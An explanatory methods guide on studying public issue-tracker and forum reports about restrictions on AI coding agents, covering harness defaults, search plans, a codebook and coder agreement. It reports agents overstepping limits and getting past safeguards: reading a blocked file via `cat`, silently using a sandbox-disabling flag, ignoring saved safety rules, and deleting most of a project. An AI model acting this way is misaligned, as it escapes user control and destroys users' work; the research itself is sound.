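# Issue trackers and forums as evidence about restrictions on AI agents

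## Agent restrictions and the public places where users report them

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to edit files, run commands, browse the web or send email. Coding agents, which write and test software, are the most common type. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google) and Cursor can all work on the programmer's computer with the same access to files as the programmer, and one session can involve hundreds of steps. Developers and users therefore place restrictions on agents. A restriction is any limit on what an agent may do, from a barrier in the operating system to a sentence telling the agent to leave a folder alone.

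Users write about these restrictions in public, mostly when something has gone wrong. They complain that an agent could not run a test, explain how they switched the prompts off, or describe the files they lost. Researchers outside the companies have few other records of how restrictions work in practice, so they collect and count such posts. To interpret a post correctly, they need to know which restriction the user ran into, since several can act on the same command.

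### The path of one tool call

The harness is the program around the model. It sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness carries out the call and returns the result, and the model produces the next call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for six coding agents and identifies three controls that harnesses place on file access: policies on built-in tools, filters on shell commands, and sandboxes. Approval prompts, safety classifiers and written instructions act at other points in the loop.

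Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the fix needs a software package that isn't installed. The model starts with the user's message and often a file of standing project rules, called CLAUDE.md in Claude Code. One rule may forbid installing anything without permission. Unless code also enforces that rule, the model may ignore it. The model may also lose the rule when the harness compacts a long session to save space. In *permission modes*, Anthropic gives the same warning about limits that a user states in conversation, and advises anyone who wants a hard guarantee to write a deny rule, which the harness enforces in code.

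The request also passes through the provider's servers, where a safety classifier may examine it. The classifier is a separate model that blocks or reroutes requests it classifies as risky. Anthropic also runs a probe that scans the results of tool calls and flags suspicious content before Claude reads it. Users see only the outcome of these checks.

How much the harness can control a tool call depends on the type of tool. The harness contains the code for built-in tools such as "read file" or "edit file", so it can compare the file's path with a policy and then allow the call, refuse it or ask the user. No built-in tool installs packages, so the model uses the shell tool for that, which runs any command a user could type. Here the harness can check only the text of the command, which a filter compares with patterns. According to UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing*, a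 rule against commands that begin with `rm -rf` does not stop a script that deletes the same files, and a rule that keeps Claude Code's Read tool away from a user's SSH keys does not stop the shell command `cat` from printing them.

When a call matches no rule, or matches one that requires a decision, the harness pauses and prompts the user to allow or deny the action. Several harnesses can now send the decision to a second model instead. Claude Code's version, auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit the project freely and passes most other actions to a classifier. By default, the classifier lets the agent install packages listed in the project's own files but blocks commands that download a script from the internet and run it.

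When a command starts in a sandbox, the operating system limits which files the command and every process it launches can write, and whether they can reach the network. If a package installation fails because of these limits, the harness may offer to run it again outside the sandbox. The sandbox usually covers only shell commands. In VS Code, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, built-in tools run outside it and go through separate permission checks.

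Policies, filters and sandboxes depend on code alone. Approval prompts and classifiers also use code to hold an action back, but a person decides on the prompt and a model decides for the classifier. Written instructions depend on the agent's own model. A partial exception is that the auto mode classifier also reads the user's messages and CLAUDE.md, and it blocks a push to a shared repository if the user has written "don't push", even where its standard rules would allow it.

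### What the main coding agents allow by default

Most users write few or no policy rules of their own, so the defaults shape what they complain about. The table below compares the defaults that Zhong and colleagues recorded with more recent documentation. "Fallback" means that the harness offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside.

| Harness | Built-in tools, project files | Built-in tools, files elsewhere | Sandbox for shell commands | More recent documentation |
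|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Prompt before writing | Prompt | Opt-in | Sessions start in auto mode; project edits need no prompt |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Prompt to read, deny writing | On, with fallback | Prompt before editing elsewhere or using the network |
| OpenCode | Allow | Prompt | None | Files elsewhere allowed without a prompt |
| Gemini CLI | Prompt before writing | Deny | Opt-in | Prompt before writing or running shell commands |
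| Cursor | Allow | Allow | On, with fallback | Classifier reviews calls that cannot use the sandbox |
| VS Code Copilot | Prompt before writing | Deny | Opt-in | Confirmation dialogs where settings require them |

The largest change is to Claude Code, which by default used to ask before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most subscription plans would start in auto mode from August 14, and newer versions extend this to every plan. The default still varies. Users who had already chosen a mode can keep it, while organizations under the HIPAA health-privacy configuration and scripted runs with no mode set start in Manual mode.

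OpenCode, an open-source agent, has become more permissive. Its older documentation lists a prompt for any path outside the project. The newer documented base policy lets the agent do everything without asking except read .env files, which often hold passwords and keys. Cursor has moved toward automatic review. Cursor's *Run Modes* dates its Auto-review mode, the recommended default, to May 29, 2026. Cursor still requires no approval to read files outside the project, but a separate protection can stop the agent from changing or deleting them automatically. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November 2026 and kept its harness, so a search for later complaints has to include both names.

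The other three have changed less. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a default sandbox that lets Codex write only to the project and temporary folders and blocks network access. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, found the same default at the end of August. Gemini CLI still asks before writing files or running commands, according to Google's *Policy engine*, and Google's *Core concepts* lists its sandbox as optional. In VS Code, Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* lists "Default approvals" as the standard mode, though an organization can set another.

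These differences affect what happens when a user needs to install a package. Codex prompts for approval because the installation needs the network. Cursor's sandbox allows access to common package registries by default, so the same command can run without a prompt. Gemini CLI prompts because it requires approval for any shell command, and OpenCode runs the command without asking. A complaint about "too many prompts" is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the harness, and often the version as well. Vaughan notes that on Linux, Codex 0.150.0 began to block file accesses that its sandbox policy could not resolve, some of which earlier versions had allowed. Users who upgraded could get new "permission denied" errors without changing any settings.

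### What users can see and control

Documentation describes how agents are meant to behave. To see what users encounter in practice, Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, walked through the permission settings of five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. The agents were the Claude chatbot, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode (which controls a remote browser), the desktop agent Claude Cowork, and Codex. Michael and Roesner found that the products tend toward one of two extremes: frequent prompts, or automatic decisions that the user can barely see or adjust.

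ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. In agent mode, they could not set any permissions for the remote browser, and the agent used Gmail there freely. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but with it on, the chatbot once created an email draft without asking for approval. The browser's console showed that the software had marked the request as needing no approval. Claude Cowork gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions began without the permission, but an old session still had it when the user reopened it. Codex had an explicit switch for automatic review, which was off by default and covered either all tools in a session or none. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, turning it on changes who reviews a request to leave the sandbox but does not change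 the sandbox's limits.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposals, nearly all from research papers, for letting users set their own permissions. The recurring aims were little work for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. No proposal fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, though most of the commercial agents did.

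Five walkthroughs is a small sample, and the products change quickly. The researchers also had to infer from outside how the agents work internally. They class all five agents as closed-source, which is not entirely accurate for Codex, because OpenAI keeps the default policy for its automatic reviewer in a public repository. The Claude case still matters for reading user reports, because a user who writes "it acted without asking me" may have encountered either a broken restriction or an automatic reviewer that worked as its developer intended. Readers often can't tell which from the post alone.

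### When a restriction binds, and four kinds of report

A restriction binds when it changes what the user or the agent would otherwise have done. Codex's closed network doesn't affect a task that needs no network, but it binds once the agent tries to download something. The term applies whether or not the change is desirable. A closed network binds both when it stops a download the user wanted and when it stops a malicious script from sending out the user's passwords. An approval prompt binds even if the user always says yes, because the user has to stop and respond. In arguing for automatic review, OpenAI says this waiting greatly reduces productivity.

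Public reports about restrictions come in four kinds. In a report of *blocked work*, a restriction stopped a legitimate task. Users in Zhong and colleagues' collection describe sandboxes that kept test suites from running. In a report of a *workaround*, the user bypassed the restriction or switched it off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

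In a *request to loosen*, the user wants the developer to relax or remove a restriction, or to provide a way around it. In *Running in Sandbox vs Allowlist* (2025), a user on Cursor's forum wrote that simple commands failed in the sandbox, and wanted the agent to work outside it and run only commands from an approved list. A reply pointed to an existing setting. In a report of a *failure to hold*, the agent did what the restriction should have prevented. In several of Zhong and colleagues' cases, a harness blocked its built-in tool from reading a file, and the agent then read the same file with `cat`.

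One post can belong to more than one kind. The forum thread contains both blocked work and a request. The lost project is easy to misclassify because the damage was severe, but the user had turned off delete protection, so the protection did not fail.

Blocked work, workarounds and requests to loosen a restriction are signs that it constrained someone. A restriction fails to hold when it should have constrained the agent but didn't, or when the agent reached the same result by another route. These four categories leave out restrictions that worked without bothering anyone. Anthropic reports that when auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user directly. The restriction has then constrained the agent, but the user may have nothing to complain about and may never notice.

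### Trackers, forums and discussion sites

An issue tracker is a public list of bug reports and feature requests for one piece of software, usually on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Each issue has a number, a date, an author and a thread of comments, and the developers can label or close it. A product forum is a message board that a company runs for its own users. Posts there may be just as structured. The Cursor thread, for example, lists the operating system and the exact version, and states that the problem did not stop the user from using Cursor. General discussion sites such as Reddit and Hacker News cover many products and have no form for these details. People who would never file a bug report post there, but they often leave out the version and settings, so a reader cannot tell which defaults applied.

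Claude Code has a public issue tracker on GitHub, but its source code is not public. Zhong and colleagues marked its default filter rules as closed and could give only an approximate count of about 150, while for Codex they counted 120 rules in some 4,700 lines of code. Users still report problems with Claude Code, which accounts for more of the 290 file-misuse reports in their study than any other harness. Closed rules make a report harder to check. An outsider checking a Codex report can look for the rule that blocked a command in the version the user names. For Claude Code, the outsider has to rely on the user's account, the documentation, and a command that prints the auto mode classifier's rules.

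Outsiders rely on issue trackers and forums because the providers publish little usage data. Codex can log every decision to approve or deny a tool call, and whether the user or a setting made it, but this export is off by default and goes to a collector that the customer chooses. Anthropic has released some totals, including that users approve 97% of permission prompts, in a post that argued for its new default. Outsiders cannot tell from such totals how often a particular restriction stops an agent, which users it affects, or what those users did next. Trackers and forums supply dated accounts of individual cases, often with the reason the user wanted the action, but they do not hold all the complaints. Anthropic asks users to report the auto mode classifier's false positives (legitimate actions that it blocks by mistake) through a feedback command inside Claude Code, and outsiders cannot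 read those reports.

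## Choosing sources and retrieving reports

Before counting complaints about a restriction, researchers must decide which posts to collect. They choose a venue and a date range, search by label or keyword, remove duplicates, and apply an inclusion rule, a written test for whether a report belongs in the study. Every step excludes reports, and some steps are more likely to exclude complaints about restrictions than other complaints.

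The loss of reports through filtering is easiest to follow in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026), a study of bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The researchers started with 26,675 issues from the three products' GitHub trackers. Of these, 6,051 were closed and labeled as bugs, and 3,864 remained after the researchers had read them. Restrictions were a small part of the study, but anyone reusing its counts needs to know how the other 22,811 issues were excluded.

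| Product | All issues | Closed and labeled as bugs | Studied | Studied, as share of all issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14,804 | 3,536 (24%) | 2,343 | 16% |
| Gemini CLI | 7,988 | 618 (8%) | 329 | 4% |
| Codex | 3,883 | 1,897 (49%) | 1,192 | 31% |
| Total | 26,675 | 6,051 (23%) | 3,864 | 14% |

### Venue and date range

Zhang and colleagues chose products with public GitHub trackers, which left out Cursor's forum and everything users of the three products wrote on Reddit or Hacker News. The venue also affects which subjects come up. In *How Developers Discuss Generative AI*, Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues (2026) studied the issue tracker of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Almost half of the relevant issues in their sample concerned bugs. Invented facts and license violations, which research on AI-generated code often stresses, made up only 2.4% and 0.6%. The researchers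 conclude that surveys and issue trackers are not interchangeable. A study can use several venues, but it should count each one separately, because the same person may post the same complaint in two places.

The date range determines which version of a restriction users were complaining about. Zhang and colleagues used issues closed by December 12, 2025, eight months before Claude Code's default changed to auto mode, so complaints about prompts in their data reflect the older default. A range that spans such a change mixes two sets of defaults, so it is better to split it at the date of the change and note the version in each report.

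Trackers also grow quickly. In the VS Code study, the number of issues that matched an AI keyword rose from 3,168 in 2024 to 20,278 in 2025, with another 14,786 in 2026 by June 9. Complaints about almost any AI feature would have risen over that period even if the feature had not become worse. Rumriankit and colleagues therefore tracked each subject's monthly share of all issues. But a subject's share can fall just because other subjects grow faster. The terminal and Jupyter notebooks lost share in their data, which they attribute to the growth of AI-related issues rather than a loss of interest.

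### Searching by label

Zhang and colleagues used GitHub's programming interface to download every closed issue with a bug label. They required issues to be closed so that each would contain enough discussion, or a confirmation that the defect was real. This rule is sensible for studying defects but poor for studying restrictions, because a restriction can stop someone's work even when it functions exactly as its developer intended.

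A Codex user whose package installation fails because the network is closed may report the failure as a bug, but the developers may relabel it as a feature request or close it as "not planned". If the user instead asks for a setting that opens the network, the issue is a feature request and never gets the bug label. Issues that the developers leave open while they consider them also drop out of the sample. Most reports of blocked work, and nearly all requests to loosen a restriction, could drop out in these ways. Reports that a restriction failed to hold are more likely to stay in, because a sandbox that lets the agent read a forbidden file is clearly defective. The sample therefore overrepresents broken restrictions relative to unwelcome ones.

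The tilt is only partial, because people apply labels loosely. Zhang and colleagues' examples of bugs include a request for scrollbars in Gemini CLI.

A closed issue in the Claude Code tracker also need not be one that a developer confirmed or fixed, because bots close many issues there. *Claude Code Issue Tracker* (azkore, 2026), an analysis that Claude researched and wrote at a GitHub user's request, counts 32,769 issues received by March 14, 2026, and estimates that bots made between 49% and 71% of all closures. The lower figure counts only issues labeled as duplicates or as stale (inactive for too long), and the upper one adds two other labels that trigger automatic closing. Both figures are inferred from labels because checking who had closed each of 26,792 issues would have exceeded GitHub's request limits. The count also ends three months after the bug study's cutoff, so it does not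 show how many of that study's 2,343 Claude Code issues a bot had closed.

The scripts behind these closures are public. One closes issues labeled "invalid" after three days, with the explanation that they don't appear to be about Claude Code. A complaint about a safety classifier, which runs on the provider's servers, could plausibly receive that label. In notes on a code change, Anthropic acknowledged that its closing script had ignored comments people posted after an issue received a warning label, and so had closed issues that users were still discussing.

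### Searching by keyword

A keyword search can find open issues, unlabeled issues and feature requests, but it also returns much irrelevant material. Rumriankit and colleagues searched the VS Code tracker for twelve terms, including "Copilot", "Claude", "LLM" and "AI assistant", and kept any issue with a match in its title, text or comments. This produced 43,806 candidates, and in a sample of 300, 44.7% mentioned an AI term only in passing. One of the terms was "Cursor", and one of the largest groups in the collection, with 708 issues, concerned the on-screen cursor and other parts of the editor's interface.

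To remove the noise, they trained a classifier on 300 issues they had labeled by hand. It kept 169 of the 300 in the sample and 25,227 of the full collection. In cross-validation, which tests the classifier on issues held back from training, its precision was 0.79 and its recall 0.84, so about one in five of the issues it kept were irrelevant and it missed about one in six of the relevant ones. A simpler filter that required AI terms to appear near each other could not have exceeded a precision of 0.60, because many reports of ordinary editor bugs contain the word "copilot".

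Words about restrictions are at least as ambiguous. "Permission" also refers to ordinary file permissions, "sandbox" to any test environment, and "blocked" to a task that is waiting for another task. A search for "permission denied" will return reports from users whose own account cannot write to a folder, whether or not they were using an agent.

Limits on GitHub's search can also cause researchers to miss reports without noticing. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for search*, a query can return at most 1,000 results and contain at most 256 characters of search text and five AND, OR or NOT operators. A query that times out returns the matches found so far, with a flag that the results may be incomplete. A researcher who searches a large tracker for "permission" may download only the 1,000 best matches and not notice that others are missing. Rumriankit and colleagues avoided this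 by running a separate query for each keyword and month, and by splitting any month that exceeded the limit. They left "GPT" out of these queries because it matched "Egypt", and looked for it only in issues they had already downloaded. They could therefore have missed issues that mentioned GPT but none of the other terms.

### Removing duplicates

Zhang and colleagues dropped issues marked as duplicates of earlier reports. That is correct for counting distinct defects, but it removes the most useful information about how many people a restriction affected, since fifty reports of one blocked command become one.

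Keeping every duplicate is no better when the tracker itself generates repeats. azkore describes such a cycle in the Claude Code tracker. A model compares each new issue with older ones and posts a list of possible duplicates. A bot closes the issue three days later unless its author objects with a thumbs-down, and another bot locks it to new comments seven days after that. Anthropic's closing script leaves a message inviting the user to open a new issue if the problem is still relevant, and the new issue can then match the locked one. By March 2026, nearly a third of all issues ever filed there (10,069) had been closed with the duplicate label. One persistent user can therefore produce several reports, and a mistaken match can hide a separate problem.

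It is better to group duplicate reports than to delete them. The researcher counts each group as one problem and records how many different accounts reported it and when. This still undercounts people who found an existing issue and added a thumbs-up or a comment, so the researcher should also record the number of these reactions.

### The inclusion rule

After collecting candidates, researchers check each one against the inclusion rule. In the bug study, two researchers did this independently and agreed closely. They removed duplicates, issues about obsolete versions or abandoned features, test issues created by developers, and issues that were not real defects, "including reports caused by user misuse or configuration errors".

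That last exclusion removes useful evidence about restrictions. Suppose a user writes a deny rule that is broader than intended, finds that the agent can no longer run the tests, and complains. The developer will rightly call this a configuration error, but the restriction still stopped legitimate work, and if many users make the same mistake, the rule format is probably confusing. A study of restrictions should keep such reports and mark them as configuration errors. Other researchers would also find it hard to draw the same line between configuration errors and bugs, because Zhang and colleagues attribute 613 of the bugs they kept (15.9%) to configuration and setup.

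Excluding reports about obsolete versions can also discard useful evidence. Developers often revise restrictions, and complaints about an older prompt or filter may be the only public record of why it changed.

### What the remaining bugs show about restrictions

Zhang and colleagues attribute 160 of the 3,864 bugs (4.1%) to permissions and security. In 85 of these, an operation failed because of insufficient permissions, and in 48, a platform's security restrictions blocked an action. The other 27 involved mishandled sensitive data, misuse of administrator rights, or wrongly set permissions for service accounts. They list 16 bugs (0.4%) in which content filtering interfered with a task under a separate heading for model behavior.

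The share of complaints that concern restrictions could be higher or lower than the roughly 4% these figures suggest. Some of the 85 may involve a user account that lacked access to a folder rather than a limit on the agent, and other reports about restrictions are probably filed under different categories. The researchers attribute 145 bugs to a model that did not follow explicit instructions, and some of those instructions will have been limits on what the agent could do. They also classified each bug by its symptom, listing 41 cases of silent or unauthorized actions, 33 of faulty access control for files and directories, and 38 of modifications beyond what the user had asked for. One bug can appear under both a cause and a symptom, so these counts cannot simply be added to the 160. The dataset is public, so someone could reclassify it with restrictions in mind.

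Raw counts of the 160 bugs also can't be used to rank the products. Claude Code had the most, with 93, followed by Codex with 57 and Gemini CLI with 10. But as a share of the bugs studied for each product, Codex is highest at 4.8%, and Claude Code (4.0%) and Gemini CLI (3.0%) are close behind. Per thousand issues of any kind in the tracker, Codex had 14.7, Claude Code 6.3 and Gemini CLI 1.3, so the rate for Codex is more than ten times that for Gemini CLI.

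Most of that gap arose before the manual check, which kept similar portions of each product's labeled bugs (66% for Claude Code, 53% for Gemini CLI and 63% for Codex). The earlier requirement that an issue be closed and labeled kept 24% of Claude Code's issues, 8% of Gemini CLI's and 49% of Codex's. Gemini CLI's maintainers may label fewer issues or leave more of them open, or its users may file more feature requests. The counts cannot distinguish these explanations. If the study had kept 31% of Gemini CLI's issues, as it did for Codex, and the additional issues had resembled those it did keep, the 10 bugs would have become about 75. Even with identical labeling, a comparison would need a denominator such as the number of users or sessions, which a tracker does not contain.

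### Topic modeling and rare subjects

Some researchers let software group the reports instead of choosing categories themselves. This method, topic modeling, finds words that tend to occur together. Its most common form treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. The researcher chooses the number of topics, then names each one after reading its most typical words and some sample documents.

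In October 2025 researchers used this approach to find out what developers of AI agents struggle with. They sorted questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, into seven topics, and 64,098 GitHub issues into thirteen. The issues came from 18 repositories, which were mostly frameworks for building agents and included none of the main commercial coding agents. The largest topic was installation problems on Stack Overflow and the behavior of workflows and interfaces on GitHub.

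The GitHub topic closest to restrictions is "Policy & Template Enforcement Friction", with 8.9% of the issues, or about 5,700. Its description covers guardrails and compliance, but also templates and rules for the format of a model's output, which don't limit what an agent may do. The words that produced the topic may also come from issue forms rather than users. The form for Dify, the largest repository in the collection, makes people confirm a "Language Policy" and asks them not to modify the template, and software that groups texts by shared words could turn such phrases into a topic. In the VS Code collection, messages from a bot that sorts issues formed much of two of the 25 largest topics. Dify is unlikely to be the main source of the GitHub topic, since 45% of the topic's issues were open, compared with 4% of Dify's. RAGFlow, a system for retrieving documents, fits better, with 49%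 of its issues open. The topic may therefore reflect one project's form or habits more than a general difficulty with guardrails, and only reading the issues would show which.

Rare subjects tend not to appear as separate topics in such an analysis. If content filtering caused 0.4% of the 64,098 issues, the same share as in the bug study, it would account for about 256 issues, while the average topic had more than 4,900. Those complaints would be spread across topics about model providers, runtime errors and workflows. On Stack Overflow, security and compliance controls are a subtopic that makes up 3% of its parent topic, but the researchers read only 33 questions from that topic, so the 3% represents a single question.

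Rumriankit and colleagues used a newer technique that groups texts by meaning, and found 125 topics in the VS Code tracker. The technique still required at least 50 issues to form a topic, and it assigned leftover issues to the nearest one. Automatic approval and sandboxing are not among the 25 largest topics, and turned up only when the researchers read a sample that included smaller topics. Topic modeling is useful at the start of a study for learning which words people use, but a topic's low rank or absence is not evidence that a restriction rarely causes trouble.

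### A query plan for one restriction

The plan below is for finding reports about Claude Code's sandbox in the product's GitHub tracker. It covers the 26 weeks from June 1 to November 29, 2026, split at August 14, when the default mode changed. Every query starts with `repo:anthropics/claude-code is:issue in:title,body` and a one-week `created:` range, then adds one search term from the table.

| Kind of report | Search terms | Likely false hits |
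|---|---|---|
| Blocked work | `sandbox "operation not permitted"`; `sandbox "permission denied"`; `sandbox network blocked` | Ordinary file-permission errors |
| Workaround | `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`; `"disable sandbox"`; `sandbox workaround` | Cases in which the agent, not the user, left the sandbox |
| Request to loosen | `sandbox allowlist`; `sandbox exception`; `sandbox "feature request"` | Requests for a stricter sandbox |
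| Failure to hold | `sandbox bypass`; `sandbox ignored`; `"outside the sandbox"` | Commands that the user had approved to run outside |

Good search terms come from real complaints. Zhong and colleagues list an issue whose title is a complaint that Claude Code "silently bypasses sandbox" through the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` flag, without showing a permission prompt. The report describes a restriction that failed to hold, since the agent used the flag and the user objected. Researchers have to read each report before classifying it, because a term that seems to indicate workarounds, such as this flag, can also find failures. In another title on the list, a user complains that Claude Code "violated its own saved safety rules" when it ran commands on remote servers. That title doesn't contain the word "sandbox", and a study of written instructions would need separate terms such as "violated",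 "ignored" and "without approval". Searching for different forms of each word can help, since users write "bypass", "bypasses" and "bypassed".

According to GitHub's *Searching issues and pull requests*, a search covers titles, descriptions and comments unless the user limits it. The plan excludes comments because bots write many of them. This misses workarounds that people post only in replies, so the researcher should read the full thread of every issue that qualifies. The plan doesn't filter by label or by open or closed status, but the researcher records both for each issue, along with the reason for closing. Searching the same terms with `reason:"not planned"` finds complaints that the developers or their bots rejected, and `no:label` finds unlabeled ones.

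Twelve terms and 27 date ranges make 324 queries. GitHub allows signed-in users 30 search requests a minute, so the search takes about eleven minutes if every result fits on one page. Any query that reaches 1,000 results needs a shorter date range, and any flagged as incomplete needs to be rerun. The researcher then merges the results by issue number and groups the duplicates.

A workable rule would include an issue if its author describes a command that Claude Code's sandbox stopped, a step taken to avoid or switch off the sandbox, a change that would let the agent do more, or an action that the sandbox should have prevented. It would exclude issues that use "sandbox" for something else, such as a test environment. Configuration errors would stay in, marked as such.

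Finally, the researcher should check what the search missed by reading a random sample of issues from the same weeks that matched none of the terms. If 200 such issues contain no relevant report, the true share among the unmatched issues could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. With the roughly 2,000 new issues a week that azkore found in March 2026, that would be up to 30 missed reports a week.

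## Classifying reports and grading their evidence

A search like this one returns hundreds of threads in which users describe problems in their own words. Before counting them, the researcher has to sort them into categories by written rules. Social scientists call this step coding and the set of rules a codebook. If one researcher counts every unwanted deletion as a failed restriction, and another counts only deletions that an active restriction should have stopped, they will get different totals from the same threads.

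### Building a codebook

Classification begins with open coding. Two or more people read the same small sample, perhaps 40 reports, and give each report short labels of their own. One person may write "tests can't reach database" where another writes "network closed". They compare labels, merge those that mean the same thing, split those that cover too much, and define each category that remains. In the next stage, closed coding, they apply these definitions to the rest of the reports without adding new categories.

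The first definitions rarely settle every case. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) recommend refining the definitions in rounds. The coders label a batch independently, measure how often they agree, discuss each disagreement, and write a decision rule to prevent the same disagreement from recurring. Once agreement has stayed at the target for two or three batches, one person can label the rest. For restrictions, one rule might be that a report is not coded as a failure to hold if the user had approved the command that did the damage.

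Examples help people classify reports as much as rules do. In *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (Camporese, Massacci and Gong, 2026), four people labeled 263 comments by students who had looked for security flaws in code. Their codebook gives each definition with a comment that fits and one that does not. The coders chose these examples after discussing their disagreements, so the examples cover the cases that people get wrong.

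### A codebook for reports about restrictions

The codebook below has seven fields. The researcher also records the harness, its version, the date and the group of duplicates the report belongs to.

| Field | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | What stopped the agent, or should have? | Approval prompt; sandbox; file or command rule; safety classifier; written instruction; unknown |
| Expectation | What did the user think the agent could or could not do? | One sentence of free text |
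| Basis | Why did the user think so? | Documentation or interface; a setting the user chose; an instruction the user wrote; the agent's past behavior; none stated |
| Operation | Did the restriction work as its developer designed it? | Yes; yes, but the user had misconfigured it; no; unknown |
| Response | What did the user do about it? | Gave up; did the task by hand; changed a setting; switched the restriction off; changed product; unknown |
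| Request | What change does the user want? | Loosen; tighten; repair; explain more clearly; none stated |
| Evidence | What is the best support for the explanation? | Reporter only; reproduced; confirmed in code; confirmed by a maintainer |

"Operation" has to be judged separately from whether the user had reason to complain, because a restriction that works as designed can still block legitimate work. The report from the Cursor user who disabled delete protection and lost most of a project is classified as "yes" under operation and "switched the restriction off" under response.

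Most fields need an "unknown" value, because people leave things out. A thread that ends without a workaround doesn't show that the user gave up.

The evidence grades come from *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026), a study of 30 incidents with coding agents. They apply to the explanation of an incident, not to whether it happened. A user may be right that a file disappeared but wrong about which control should have protected it. An account counts as reproduced when someone else produces the same behavior, or when a controlled comparison isolates the cause. The grade does not rise when more users repeat one person's theory.

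### Measuring agreement between coders

If two people apply the codebook to the same reports and often disagree, the definitions are too vague to support a count. The simplest measure is the share of reports on which they agree, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

P is the share of items on which the coders agreed. E is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each coder assigned yes and no at random, keeping their own overall proportions of each. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

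Suppose two coders decide, for each of 200 reports, whether a restriction failed to hold.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 4 | 6 |
| Coder A: no | 6 | 184 |

They agree on 188 reports, so P is 0.94. Each says yes to 10 reports, or 5%. By chance, both would say yes to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the reports and no to 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so E is 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

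Nearly all of the 94% agreement concerns reports that obviously did not belong in the category. Of the 16 reports that at least one coder placed in the category, both coders agreed on only four. If the category had covered half of the reports, the same 12 disagreements would have given a kappa of 0.88. Kappa thus depends on how common a category is, and some statisticians think it understates agreement on rare ones. It is best published with the four numbers in the table.

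Percent agreement also depends on the number of categories. For *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, a November 2026 review of software engineering research, two people classified 88 papers. They agreed on 65.9% of the papers when choosing from 22 research problems and on 86.4% when choosing from three categories. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, are close, at 0.62 and 0.68, because two people seldom pick the same one of 22 categories by chance.

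There is no natural cutoff for an acceptable value. A common scale calls 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but its inventors chose the bands by judgment. Baltes and colleagues cite stricter advice for Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that allows more than two coders and missing labels. Under that advice, researchers discard data below 0.667 and draw only tentative conclusions below 0.8. Researchers should calculate agreement for each field and each important category, since a good average can hide a category that coders apply inconsistently.

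Coders also have to work independently. In the security study, people reached kappas of 0.93 to 0.98, but each reviewer was checking labels that a colleague had already assigned. Accepting an existing label is easier than arriving at the same one alone, so these figures probably overstate how clear the definitions were.

### Labeling by language models

Large trackers receive far more issues than a small team can read. A language model can label them all if the team gives it the codebook and one issue at a time, but it is hard to know how often the labels are wrong and in which direction.

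Camporese and colleagues had four models do the work of one of their human coders. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 86%, but average kappa ranged from only 0.26 for GPT-5 to 0.61 for Qwen3-Max. Two of the models did well at recognizing comments in which a student had found no vulnerability, with kappas above 0.8, but none did well at recognizing unclear answers. Adding definitions to the prompt helped a little, and adding examples as well made no consistent difference. The models date from 2025, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones, but the gap between accuracy and kappa will reappear wherever categories are rare.

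A different problem with more recent models is that the human labels may be no better than the model's. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three trained people and five models applied 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI service. Overlap between two coders was the number of codes both assigned divided by the number that either assigned. It averaged 0.52 between people but only 0.30 between people and models, so the models did worse by the usual standard.

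An education researcher then compared pairs of labelings without knowing who or what had produced them. The researcher had a preference in 515 human-model pairs and chose the human labeling in 51.5% of them. The researcher favored the models on 12 codes, often because people had applied the code too narrowly, and favored people on another 15 that required inferring a purpose the teacher had not stated. Only one researcher judged the pairs, so another expert might have sided with the human coders more often. Still, when a person and a model disagree, it is better to examine the case than to assume the model is wrong.

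In restriction reports, users usually state outright which change they want, so a model can probably label that field well. A person should check whether a restriction worked as designed, because that often depends on documentation or code outside the thread.

The basic check is to compare the model's labels with human labels before using it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, used 100 human labels for each task to test 9 to 11 models with several prompt wordings. Agreement between people gives a benchmark. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, the model's agreement with each of the two human coders on the 22 research problems (a kappa of 0.64 or higher) was slightly above the coders' agreement with each other.

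A random sample of 100 labeled reports is too small to check how well a model identifies a rare category. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports describe a restriction that really failed to hold, and the model finds 80% of them but also flags 10% of the others. It will flag 40 real cases and 95 false ones, which gives an estimated failure rate of 13.5% instead of 5%, even though its overall accuracy is almost 90%. A random sample of 100 would contain only about five real cases, too few to measure how many the model misses.

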